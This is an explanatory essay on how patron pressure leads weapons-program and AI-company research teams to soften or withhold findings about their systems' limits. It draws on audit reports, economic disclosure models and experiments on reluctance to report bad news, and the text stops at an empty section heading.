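# How Patron Pressure Shapes What Research Teams Disclose About the Limits of Their Systems

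## What patron pressure is and how it reaches a technical report

Patron pressure is the way a research team's dependence on other people's money or approval affects what the team reports about its own work. The people who build missiles, spacecraft or artificial intelligence (AI) systems rarely pay for them. They depend on a patron, such as a funder, military customer, executive or investor, who controls the money, the contract, the promotion or the permission to continue. The patron usually knows the system less well than the team does and has to rely on the team's reports. Because those reports also help determine whether the team keeps its funding, a team that finds a fault has an incentive to play it down.

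A limit is a known or suspected failure, hazard, missing capability or untested condition of a system. A radar that fails in heavy rain has a limit, and so does one that nobody has tested in heavy rain. The missing test is easier to leave out of a report because there is no bad result to hide. Disclosure means telling a superior, the patron, a regulator or the public what the team knows about a limit. A company can disclose a fault to its regulator without telling its customers.

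*Weapons Acquisition* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), drew on fifteen years of the office's own reviews to explain why weapons programs kept running into the same trouble. The auditors concluded that everyone involved was behaving sensibly. A sponsor who described the risks objectively, or tested a prototype thoroughly, exposed the program to delay or cancellation, and the auditors thought it unreasonable to expect sponsors to do that. Their explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied. They also pointed to a few programs that had gone well, among them the F-16 fighter, which had steady funding and less demanding performance goals, and so less need to oversell. The contrast is only suggestive, because the auditors chose these programs for their success, and an easier goal helps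 a program whatever anyone reports about it.

Some patrons want to know about a system's faults. A pilot wants to know if the ejection seat sticks, and an investor who plans to hold shares for twenty years may want to know too. But even patrons who want to hear about faults can discourage teams from reporting them by rewarding success.

### Lying, optimism, selective disclosure and secrecy

A report can make a missile look better than it is for several reasons, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

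The team may have lied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe, made so that someone else will believe it. An engineer who writes that the missile flew 900 kilometers, knowing that it flew 600, is lying.

Or the team may have been sincerely optimistic. An engineer who expects the missile to reach 900 kilometers by next year, and says so in the report, is not lying even if it never does. From outside, such optimism is hard to tell from deception. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) treats strategic misrepresentation (shading an estimate on purpose to get a project approved) and optimism bias (an honest tendency to expect things to go well) as separate biases. Two critics of this line of research, Love and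 Ahiaga-Dagbui, replied in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* that no evidence shows either deception or delusion to be the main cause of low estimates for transport projects, though they accept that both sometimes play a part. A missed forecast therefore proves little by itself. Showing that a team misled anyone requires some record of what its members believed when they wrote.

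Selective disclosure is reporting the favorable part of what is known and leaving out the rest, without saying anything false. If a missile flew eleven times and missed seven, the statement "The missile hit its target in four tests" is true but omits the misses. This is not a lie on the standard definition, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers would count any withholding of information with intent to deceive as one. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also distinguishes lying from withholding, spin and partial truth. Selective disclosure is hard to catch because a reader who checks the report sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong with it.

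Legitimate secrecy also leaves information out, but because publishing it would do harm. For example, an enemy could use the range at which a radar loses a target, and a poisoner could use the exact prompts that get a chatbot to explain a nerve agent. A fair test is whether someone with the power to act still gets the full version. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets rules for handling severe risks, the AI company Anthropic writes risk reports and may redact what it publishes. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, an independent third party must review a report that Anthropic deems "significantly redacted" if the model is also "highly capable", which is a very high bar. Anthropic therefore judges for itself whether its redactions are significant. Secrecy of this kind is easy to defend but also easy to abuse, because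 readers can't see whether a redaction hides something dangerous or merely embarrassing.

Real reports mix all of these. A team may start sincerely hopeful, get a few bad results, and begin leaving them out while it waits for better ones.

### The routes from patron to report

Patron pressure most obviously reaches a report through money, and the renewal of funding is one way this happens. A laboratory whose grant ends in June has a reason to leave an unexplained failure out of its May report. In the weapons programs that GAO described in 1992, a budget request had to pass review by the armed service, the defense secretary's office, the President's office and at least four committees of Congress. Bad news could cost a program money at any of these stages, so making information palatable took priority over making it objective.

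Milestone payments create pressure over a shorter period. A contractor who gets paid when the prototype flies will be tempted to fly it before the software is ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) still found programs passing early reviews on incomplete knowledge and overly optimistic assumptions while appearing to be "on track". A milestone can also be defined too loosely for the patron to learn much from it. The F-35 fighter program paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to improve on-time delivery, but they could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

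Competition between bidders adds to the pressure. If two firms offer a radar and only one admits that its design has never worked in rain, the honest firm may lose the contract. Program managers inside government face similar pressure. In 2005 GAO found that the Pentagon started many more programs than it could afford, which pushed managers to give optimistic cost estimates and promise too much. The managers thought their biggest obstacles were unstable funding and changing requirements, and that nobody could fairly hold them accountable for things outside their control.

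Patron pressure reaches individuals directly through promotion. An officer with one year left in a post may prefer that a difficult test take place the year after. The Pentagon is now changing these incentives. Lehrer, Sopcisak and colleagues (2025), in *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform*, summarize a November 2025 memorandum that ties managers' bonuses to delivery times, competition and mission outcomes, makes poor performance or chronic delay grounds for removal, and sets terms of at least four years. Longer terms should make managers less tempted to leave problems for their successors, but the delivery bonuses plausibly give them more reason to keep quiet about anything that would cause a delay. It is unclear which effect is larger.

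Launch dates limit what a report includes, even when no one orders anything left out. If a company has announced a new model for Tuesday, that day's report will not include the results of a safety test that needs three more weeks.

Secrecy rules can keep a finding from being shared even when everyone means well. An engineer who discovers a flaw in a classified sensor is not allowed to describe it to the uncleared colleague who would know how to fix it. The rules also limit what overseers can publish. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of July 2026, which covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, omits some programs from its detailed assessments because those programs were classified.

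The last route is publication control, the power to decide whether, when and in what form a finding comes out. A company can let its researchers study a model's failures freely and then hold their paper until the model is off the market.

### A weapons program's reporting line

A reporting line is the chain of people a finding must pass through before it reaches someone who can act on it. In a US weapons program, it starts with an engineer, usually at a contractor, who might notice that a missile's seeker loses its target in rain. The engineer can report this as a failure, call it an anomaly, or wait for another test. All three may be reasonable, because a single odd result often means nothing.

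The finding then goes to the program manager, the official responsible for delivering the weapon and usually also for reporting on its progress. Because the manager has both duties, the finding is most exposed to pressure at this step. The manager chooses whether the next briefing presents the seeker as a serious risk, presents it as a risk under control, or leaves it out.

The November 2025 memorandum places a portfolio acquisition executive above the manager. This executive runs a group of related programs and, according to Lehrer and colleagues, reports directly to the service's acquisition executive. Congress put program management under such executives in the defense act for fiscal 2026, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters*. Fewer layers leave fewer people who can weaken a finding, but also fewer who might insist on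 it. These executives may also trade away requirements to speed delivery, and a limit can disappear along with the requirement. If a missile no longer has to work in rain, for example, its seeker's trouble in rain no longer counts as a failure. Relaxing a requirement can be sound, but it can also hide a fault. GAO reported that a radar jammer passed its reliability standard after the Navy redefined the standard to exclude software failures.

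The finding goes from the service to the defense secretary and then to Congress, which approves the funding. Its readers there have commitments of their own. The 1992 auditors observed that an official who approves a program at one review tends to defend it at the next, and that members of Congress feel real pressure to support programs that bring work to their voters. Sometimes the report does not arrive. According to GAO, the Pentagon issued no comprehensive Selected Acquisition Reports, its standard accounts of major programs, for fiscal 2024. Officials explained that the budget request had lacked the multi-year spending plan, which may well be the real reason.

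Independent testers sit outside this reporting line and evaluate the system without answering to those who build or sell it. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code lets the head of the Pentagon's test office communicate directly with the defense secretary without anyone's approval. Inside the programs, specialists are losing independence. The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the U.S. Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since 2025) gives portfolio executives direct supervisory authority over testing and engineering staff and makes technical experts accountable to program leaders. The department argues that too many specialists, some without enough expertise, have caused delays and cost overruns, and that experts who work with a program will still apply engineering judgment to keep it safe. The department may be right, but a specialist with bad news about a weapon will more often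 answer to the person whose schedule the news disrupts.

### An AI company's reporting line

At an AI company, disclosure begins with a research team, which might find that an unreleased model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus. The team decides how thoroughly to test the model and how to write up the results. A weak test can understate the model's abilities before anyone else sees the results, because a model given little time or few tools will seem less capable than it is.

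Safety staff then judge how serious the finding is, and they can soften it when they decide whether it crosses a danger threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. The duties remain, and in May OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach, but different staff now handle the findings.

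The next level is the board. OpenAI's safety committee is part of its nonprofit parent's board and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety practice across the whole organization. Boards mostly see what executives bring them, so it matters that staff have another way to raise concerns. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to a designated officer. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to be independent of the company's investors, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

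An outside evaluator is an organization outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safeguards, usually with access the company grants. If that access is narrow, the evaluator can miss a system's limits even when nobody conceals a document. Regulators are the next group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, sets out how the company plans to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The public gets the system card, which describes a model's tests, abilities and risks. The company that develops the model writes the card and publishes it with the model, so it has the final say over the text.

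Patrons sit at different points in the two lines. Congress, a patron of the weapons program, is at the far end and has auditors and a tester to help it check what happens earlier in the line. An AI company's executives, who are the research team's patrons, are in the middle, with investors behind them. Unless someone goes around them, the team's findings reach the regulator and the public only after the people with money at stake have handled them.

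### What known cases leave out

Most known cases of softened reports are failures that came to light. The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft is famous because the defense secretary canceled it in 1991, and outsiders know about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 because the two sides disputed it in public. Nobody investigates a glossy report on a system that then worked, and an honest report that led to a quiet repair leaves hardly any trace. The known cases therefore can't show how often reports written under pressure are softened. Calculating that rate would require the number of softened reports and the number of all reports written under similar pressure, and the cases supply only an unknown share of the first number. Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because someone on almost any large project has written a memo about their worries, and people look for it only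 after a disaster.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. It uses the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which brought the firm's former clients under unusual scrutiny whether or not anyone already suspected them. If these clients were about as dishonest as other firms, any extra fraud found among them is fraud that ordinary scrutiny misses. The paper concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Even the extra scrutiny must have missed some fraud, so the estimated hidden share is a lower bound. The figure does not apply to engineering reports, where leaving out a bad test often breaks no law, and no comparable event has opened the files of every weapons program or AI company at once.

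Other kinds of evidence fill parts of the gap. Formal models show when withholding bad news is advantageous and when a reader should take silence as bad news, but not how often those conditions hold. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the pressure and can see whether it causes the omission, though usually with small stakes and among strangers. Large comparisons of sponsored and independent studies come closest to showing how often pressure affects disclosure, in the fields where someone has made them. Inquiry records are better for mechanism, because investigators with access to the files can find where a warning stopped. Researchers can compare what the audience saw at a staged demonstration with what the system could do at the time, and an accident settles whether the hazard was real. The case of a whistleblower, an insider who reports a concealed danger or wrongdoing to someone able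 to act on it, can show the personal consequences of speaking up, though often through two conflicting accounts. Developers' own publications can be counted and compared from year to year, but they contain only what got past publication control. A change in reporting rules allows a before-and-after comparison if someone collected data before the change.

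## What models of disclosure predict about withheld bad news

If a patron knows that a team has tested its missile but hears nothing about the result, the patron should suspect that the test went badly. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions, such suspicion among buyers leads sellers to disclose every result, even the worst. A team that wants funding is in much the same position as a seller.

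### Why silence should not pay

Suppose a team has fired ten missiles. The patron knows this and can check the record of hits, so the team can't lie about the number of hits, but it can keep quiet. Before hearing anything, the patron considers every number from zero to ten equally likely.

Suppose at first that only a team with ten hits reports. A silent team then has between zero and nine hits, or 4.5 on average, and the patron values it accordingly. But every team with five or more hits would rather report its result than be valued as if it had 4.5. Once those teams report, a silent team has between zero and four hits, or two on average. Teams with three or four hits then report too, which lowers the average to one, so the team with two hits does the same. The team with one hit follows, because the average of zero and one is a half. Only a team with no hits gains nothing by reporting, so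 the patron can infer that a silent team had none.

Milgrom's proof is shorter. A patron who reasons correctly values every silent team at the average of the silent teams' true results. A team with a result above that average would have done better to report it, so no silent team has one. If none of their results is above the average, none can be below it either. The silent teams must therefore all have the same result, and the patron values each of them correctly.

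Vague statements don't help the team. In Grossman's example, a seller labels a box of apples "at least six." A buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same reasoning, a patron who knows of eleven firings and reads "The missile hit its target in four tests" should conclude that seven missed. This reasoning requires no past experience with the seller and holds even if the seller is a monopolist. If teams and patrons behaved this way, a ban on lying would make a duty to disclose unnecessary.

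Milgrom pointed out that the argument works only if the buyer can verify both the facts in the report and the statement "I have reported everything I know." A patron can check a hit by looking at the target, but it is much harder to check that there was no twelfth firing.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to consider only a few of the seller's facts. The seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This inference works only if the buyer knows how many facts there were. If test scores fall evenly between 0 and 1, the best three of ten average 0.82 and the best three of thirty 0.94. A patron who sees three high scores and doesn't know the number of tests can't tell whether the system is good or was just tested many times.

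### When the patron can't tell whether there is a result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not hurt the firm's earnings if disclosed. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager who knows nothing cannot credibly prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for an uninformed one (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*). Likewise, a team whose missile failed can pass for one that hasn't tested yet.

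A simple case shows how much the team can hide. The system's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The team has evidence of the quality with probability *p*, and the patron knows *p* but not whether this team has evidence. A team with evidence discloses it if the quality is above a threshold *t* and otherwise says nothing.

The patron can meet silence for two reasons. With probability 1 − *p* the team has no evidence, and the quality averages 1/2. With probability *pt* the team has evidence below the threshold, and the quality averages *t*/2. The patron's best estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two. A team exactly at the threshold gets the same valuation whether it speaks or not, so this estimate must equal *t*:

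*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

| Chance that the team has evidence (*p*) | Threshold (*t*) | Teams hiding a result, as a share of all teams | Teams hiding a result, as a share of silent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
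| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

When half of all teams have evidence, a team with a worthless system can keep quiet and get credit for a quality of 0.41. That credit falls to 0.09 when 99 in 100 teams have evidence.

The patron's estimate of silent teams is still right on average, but teams with no evidence lose out. Their systems average 0.5, but at *p* = 0.9 the patron values them at 0.24 because most silent teams are hiding something. The patron loses too, because it can't tell a system that failed its test from one that nobody has tested.

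More testing alone does not solve the problem. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold a lot but barely changes the share of all teams that hide a result, because more teams now have a result to hide. Letting the patron know which tests each team has run helps much more. The patron then no longer has to guess whether a silent team has evidence, and the full-disclosure argument applies again to every team that does. Clinical trial registries rest on this idea. However, a team that must disclose every test may run fewer of them. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of this literature, lists work on how a duty to report affects the incentive to gather information.

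Bad news is easier to withhold when silence could have an innocent explanation. A missing spending plan may have held up the Pentagon's acquisition reports for fiscal 2024, so Congress could not infer from their absence alone that the programs were in trouble.

The option to withhold bad news may also affect which projects teams choose. Guttman and Meng (2021), in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, added project choice to Dye's model and found that this option is worth more on a riskier project. This gives a manager some reason to prefer risk, since the manager can report good results and withhold bad ones.

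Dye's explanation would look wrong if a team kept hiding bad results at the same rate, without losing any money, even after patrons learned exactly which tests it had run.

### When disclosure has a cost

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, teams stay silent for a different reason. The patron knows that the team has a result, but disclosing it lowers the team's payoff by *c*, for example because a competitor or an enemy can use it. With quality again between 0 and 1, a team at the threshold *T* gets *T* − *c* if it discloses and *T*/2, the average quality of the silent teams, if it doesn't. These are equal when *T* = 2*c*. A team therefore withholds every result below 0.2 if *c* is 0.1, and discloses nothing if *c* is 0.5 or more.

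Silence is then ambiguous for another reason. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, lecture slides on the model, Zhu (2015) says that the news may be bad, or good but not good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it. A navy that says nothing about its new radar may have a poor radar or a fairly good one whose range it would rather not reveal. A list of tests won't help, because the patron already knows that the result exists. Lowering the cost of disclosure would help, for instance by letting an auditor with a security clearance read the full file. If a team still hid results that such an auditor could see at no cost to the team, this model could not explain why.

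Zhu also notes that the cost may fall as the information ages, which could explain why some firms report late. But a late report is equally consistent with a manager withholding bad news in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it.

All these models have trouble explaining why managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often firms forecast bad news. The likely cause is the assumption that managers care only about today's share price. Managers also worry about lawsuits and about whether anyone will believe them next year. *The kind of silence*, a paper on reputation and disclosure, describes earlier work in which a reputation for candor raises a firm's value because investors think the firm is less likely to be hiding something. A laboratory that expects to deal with the same funder for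 twenty years may therefore report a failed test that a one-time bidder would withhold.

Verrecchia openly acknowledges that the results are fragile. In one version of the cost model, a manager discloses more often when they know much more than the market does. Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion from assumptions that seem just as sensible. The models explain why a team might withhold bad news better than they predict how often it will.

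### Claims that nobody can check

The models so far assume that the team can keep quiet but can't lie. But a patron can't check much of what they want to know, so the team could lie about it. When an engineer says that the software will be ready by spring, for example, the patron has nothing to inspect. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can verify it.

The standard model is Crawford and Sobel's, from 1982. Its main result, as Verrecchia summarizes it, is that a report of this kind can carry some information if the two sides' interests are not too far apart. Suppose quality again lies between 0 and 1, and the team wants the patron's estimate to be too high by an amount *b*. It may not want the highest possible estimate, because a patron who relied on a hopeless system would soon find out. The team can't convey an exact figure. If the patron believed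 exact figures, a team with a quality of 0.4 and a *b* of 0.1 would say 0.5, and the patron would learn to discount it.

The team can still credibly say "poor" or "good." Suppose it says "poor" when the quality is below a cutoff *a*. The patron then estimates *a*/2 after "poor" and (1 + *a*)/2 after "good." A team at the cutoff wants the patron to estimate *a* + *b*, so it is indifferent between the two words only if *a* + *b* lies halfway between the two estimates. This gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*. At *b* = 0.1, the team says "poor" only when the quality is below 0.3. At *b* = 0.25, the cutoff reaches zero, so the team says "good" whatever it has found and the patron learns nothing. More pressure makes the team's reports less informative even though the patron sees through the exaggeration.

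According to Verrecchia, later work found that a claim can be more credible when it has two audiences with different interests. For example, a company that wants investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is weak has to be more careful if both are listening. Later work also found that repeated dealings can help even more, and may be enough to make full honesty worthwhile.

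Grossman's other solution is to replace the claim with a warranty. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down. A seller who offers to cover the whole loss from a breakdown doesn't need the buyer's trust, and the buyer should assume that a seller who offers less is selling something worse. A patron could ask a contractor to pay for every missile that fails. This works if failures come soon and everyone can see them, but it is of little use for a weapon that may never be fired in war, or for an accident so large that the contractor could not pay for it.

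The cheap-talk models would lose support if patrons regularly got precise, accurate forecasts from teams that had much to gain by exaggerating, that nobody could check, and that would never need the patron again.

### Reporting what the boss already believes

Inside an organization, the person who judges a report often has an opinion about the answer. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives subordinates a reason to conform to that opinion. Suppose a manager pays an engineer to find out how far a missile will fly. The manager can't observe the engineer's effort or measure the result objectively, but has a rough estimate of the range, so the obvious way to judge the work is to compare the engineer's figure with that estimate. The engineer knows this, so if the tests suggest 600 kilometers and the manager seems to believe 900, reporting 750 is safer than reporting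 600.

The pressure to conform comes from the need to reward effort that can't be observed, so it doesn't require a manager who is vain or dislikes bad news. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay entirely to keep its workers honest, and that conformity leads to more centralized decisions.

Prendergast's mechanism predicts that a team will agree with its boss, overstating its system's abilities to an enthusiastic one and understating them to a skeptical one. If engineers were equally optimistic under both, something other than Prendergast's mechanism would have to explain it.

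Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the supposed trade-off between effort and honesty by showing that under a well-designed contract, the worker will both work hard and report truthfully. This is a real objection, but it leaves open how many firms have such contracts. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that the problem belongs mainly to government, because a private firm that relies on yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government agency has no such check. The argument applies well to a weapons program, which can go on for many years before its weapons are used in a war. It is weaker for a company whose investors pay for promises, because the company may collect the money long before anyone finds a fault in its product.

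A team can also distort its advice even when it wants nearly the same thing as its patron. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an adviser who knows how good several projects are and wants the patron to choose the best, but gives no weight to what the patron could gain by funding none of them. The adviser leans toward the project that will look better to the patron, sometimes even when another would be better for them both. A laboratory might propose a laser instead of a more useful but dull sensor because it expects the funder to turn the sensor down.

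### Honest bids that turn out too optimistic

A patron can end up with an inflated promise even if nobody withholds or distorts anything. Suppose that five firms bid to build the same radar, which would cost any of them $100 million. Each bids an honest estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of $20 million, and the patron picks the lowest bid. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five bids is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true cost, or about $77 million, so the project goes about $23 million over budget.

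The effect grows with the number of bidders, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 1.54 with ten, so more competition makes the winning bid less reliable. If some firms estimate more carelessly than others, the careless ones will also win more than their share.

Milgrom describes the same effect, known as the winner's curse, in auctions for oil rights. A bidder is more likely to win after overestimating the oil than after underestimating it, so even bidders with unbiased estimates overvalue the tracts they win. They can protect themselves by bidding less and gathering better information. A radar contractor can do the same, but has less reason to if the patron pays for overruns. The patron could also add a correction to the winning bid, but would need to know how large the bidders' errors usually are.

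The radar example bears on the dispute between Flyvbjerg and the critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui over why large projects cost more than promised. The five firms' estimates erred in both directions, and the patron's choice removed the ones that were too high. So even if honest mistakes fall on both sides, the fact that nearly all approved projects cost more than promised does not prove strategic misrepresentation, or deliberate shading.

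Selection doesn't rule out shading. A rule that picks the lowest bid also rewards a firm that lowers its bid on purpose, so both causes may be at work in the same project. An overrun alone fits either explanation, but other evidence could in principle separate them. If selection is the whole explanation, the losing bids should be too high on average, by enough to offset the low winning bids, and overruns should shrink where the patron had little choice. (A single bidder doesn't always mean little choice, because the project may still have beaten other projects for the money.) If firms are shading, the losing bids should be too low as well, and the firms' own files should contain higher figures than the ones they submitted.

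### Patrons who don't draw the inference

Most of these models assume that the patron interprets silence correctly. Suppose instead that a funding committee is voting on a team that everyone knows has evidence. Half the members assume that a silent team is average, with a quality of 0.5, and the other half correctly infer how bad the hidden results are likely to be. If the grant depends on the average of their estimates, the team benefits from hiding any result below 1/3. Full disclosure therefore requires readers who are suspicious of silence as well as facts that can be checked, and laboratory experiments have tested how suspicious people are.

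A patron may also have reasons not to be suspicious. An official who approved a program at an earlier review and now has to defend that decision gains little by asking why a test result is missing.

The models above also mostly have one team speaking to one patron. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that whether a second speaker helps the patron depends on whether concealment or disclosure is costly. When hiding or falsifying information has a cost, one speaker's openness can encourage the others to be open too. When disclosing has a cost, each speaker may reveal less because the others might reveal the information instead, and the patron can be worse off with more speakers. A second laboratory that checks a missile's seeker is therefore more likely to help if concealing a failure is penalized than if each laboratory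 has to risk its own funding to report one.

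## Experiments and large comparisons of sponsored research

In the models, teams withhold bad news because reporting it would cost them money. But people also hold back bad news when they have nothing to lose by sharing it. Psychologists call this the mum effect, from Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser's phrase "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages."

An earlier study had supported the idea only indirectly, because its participants were also trying to make a good impression. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* reports that Rosen and Tesser designed a 1970 experiment to discount other influences, such as the recipient's past treatment of the messenger, any role relationship between them, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the news. According to the management site Think Insights, people still passed on good news more fully and spontaneously than bad. They also varied more in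 how willing and obliged they felt to deliver bad news than good, which suggests that they had no clear rule to follow for bad news.

The effect has held up fairly well, and *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) calls it robust. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), O'Neal, Levine and Frank planted apparently lost postcards on public transportation in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more cards with good news for the recipient than with bad news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. The finders didn't know the recipients, so fear of an angry reaction can't easily explain the difference.

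*It's More Than Self-Presentation* compared how 309 people in an experiment shared good and bad news in face-to-face conversation, text messages and email. Messengers were more reluctant to share bad news than good news, whichever channel the recipient had used to contact them. A private fear of upsetting the recipient may explain this reluctance better than worry about how the messenger would look. If so, asking engineers to email their bad test results instead of presenting them in a meeting may not help much.

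None of the messengers in these experiments had a budget to protect, so the experiments measure how reluctant people are even without pressure from a patron. An engineer whose funding depends on a missile is presumably more reluctant.

### Silence in a disclosure game

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied disclosure under money-like incentives in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In their game, a sender chooses whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then acts. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. If both sides had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, the receiver would have taken silence as bad news and senders would have disclosed almost everything.

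The researchers also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would act, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so the senders were not making a mistake that a lesson in game theory would correct.

Receivers were too trusting when they played without repeated feedback. This matters because some patrons get much more feedback than others. A funder of weather forecasts can check them every morning, but a government that buys a nuclear missile may never learn what the contractor left out. A professional buyer, though, has seen more sales pitches than the average player and may be harder to fool.

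The game also made it easy for receivers to be suspicious in one respect, because they knew the sender had something to reveal, whereas the patron in Dye's model does not know this.

Even a clear warning may have no effect. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) describes a laboratory experiment on the "deaf effect." People tended to ignore bad news about a project if the person reporting it did not seem credible or did not have the job of reporting it. An engineer who goes around the program manager to warn a general has this disadvantage, whereas an independent tester formally has the job of reporting problems.

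### Role-plays about failing software projects

Experiments on software projects more closely resemble the situation of a research team. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) tested what makes people reluctant to report that a project is in trouble. They varied how much damage the participant's silence would cause and how much wrongdoing the participant had observed. Their model explained a significant part of the differences in reluctance. Reporting inside the organization worked somewhat differently from reporting outside it.

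Fifteen years later, Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) ran nearly the same experiment in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*. They confirmed the central finding that people who think someone should report a problem feel more responsible for reporting it, but only for reports to people inside the organization. They did not confirm some other links. Greater perceived risk did not reliably make people think the problem should be reported, and perceived wrongdoing had no significant effect on their sense of responsibility. People who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, whereas the original experiment had found them less reluctant.

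Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals, and the laws that followed, may have changed how people think about reporting. That's possible, but some of the original links may also have been weak. Either way, a company that tells its engineers they are all responsible for safety can't assume they will tell their managers more.

Two other influences are whether an organization rewards or punishes reporting bad news and whether the news is likely to come out anyway. *Reporting bad news about software projects* (Tan, Smith and colleagues, 2003) tested both in the United States and Singapore. According to a summary in *Will They Report It?* (Sajeev and Crnković), the Americans responded more to the organization's climate and the Singaporeans more to the chance of keeping the problem hidden. In another experiment, by Keil and colleagues, an opportunity to shift the blame significantly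 affected Americans' willingness to report bad news but not South Koreans'. A remedy that works in experiments with people from one country may therefore work less well with people from another.

Sajeev and Crnković repeated part of Keil's role-play with 37 graduate students of software engineering, about 70% of whom had work experience. Each played a project leader who discovers a serious fault that nobody else knows about and that will eventually cost the client a lot of money. The leader is about to move abroad for a promotion, which will go ahead whether or not they report the fault, so the choice will not affect their career. Asked whether they would tell their supervisor, on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 7 (definitely not), the students gave an average answer of 2, or "highly likely." Asked whether they would report the fault to someone above the supervisor if the supervisor ignored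 them, they gave an average answer of 3.93, almost exactly "undecided."

Telling a supervisor and telling people above the supervisor seem to be two separate decisions. Willingness to tell the supervisor's boss and willingness to tell a senior executive had a correlation of 0.86, but willingness to tell the supervisor had correlations of only 0.5 and 0.33 with the other two. Keil and colleagues had averaged all three answers into one score, which hides the difference. This matters in a long reporting line. If each of five people passes on a warning four times out of five, only about a third of warnings reach the end.

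The students' livelihoods did not depend on their answers, and saying that you would report a fault is easier than reporting one. The scenario also removed any fear of retaliation, so real project leaders are probably less candid than these results suggest. The researchers found no significant difference between students with and without work experience, but with 37 participants they could have detected only a large one. Program managers, unlike the students, have spent years on a program and may honestly believe that the fault is nearly fixed.

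Workplace research has produced similar findings. In Entrepreneur, researchers who had published 14 studies of project reporting over fifteen years concluded that executives can't rely on project staff to report a project's status accurately. In one of their examples, employees at Providian Trust told the chief executive that a $22 million computer upgrade was going well when it was not. Insiya Hussain and Subra Tangirala found that as more frontline employees knew about a problem, each became less willing to raise it with top management, according to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). A team may therefore fail to report a fault that all its members know about, because each assumes that someone else has reported it.

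Surveys can reach employees whose jobs are at stake. *Can we talk?* (2021) surveyed staff at a large healthcare organization over three weeks about the conditions under which subordinates keep bad news from their supervisors. But staff who are afraid to tell a supervisor about a mistake may also be afraid to fill in the questionnaire, while those with a grievance may be eager to, so a low response rate could bias the result in either direction. Hospital staff also report to supervisors rather than funders, so their answers provide little evidence about the pressure of a contract renewal.

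### Sponsored and independent medical studies

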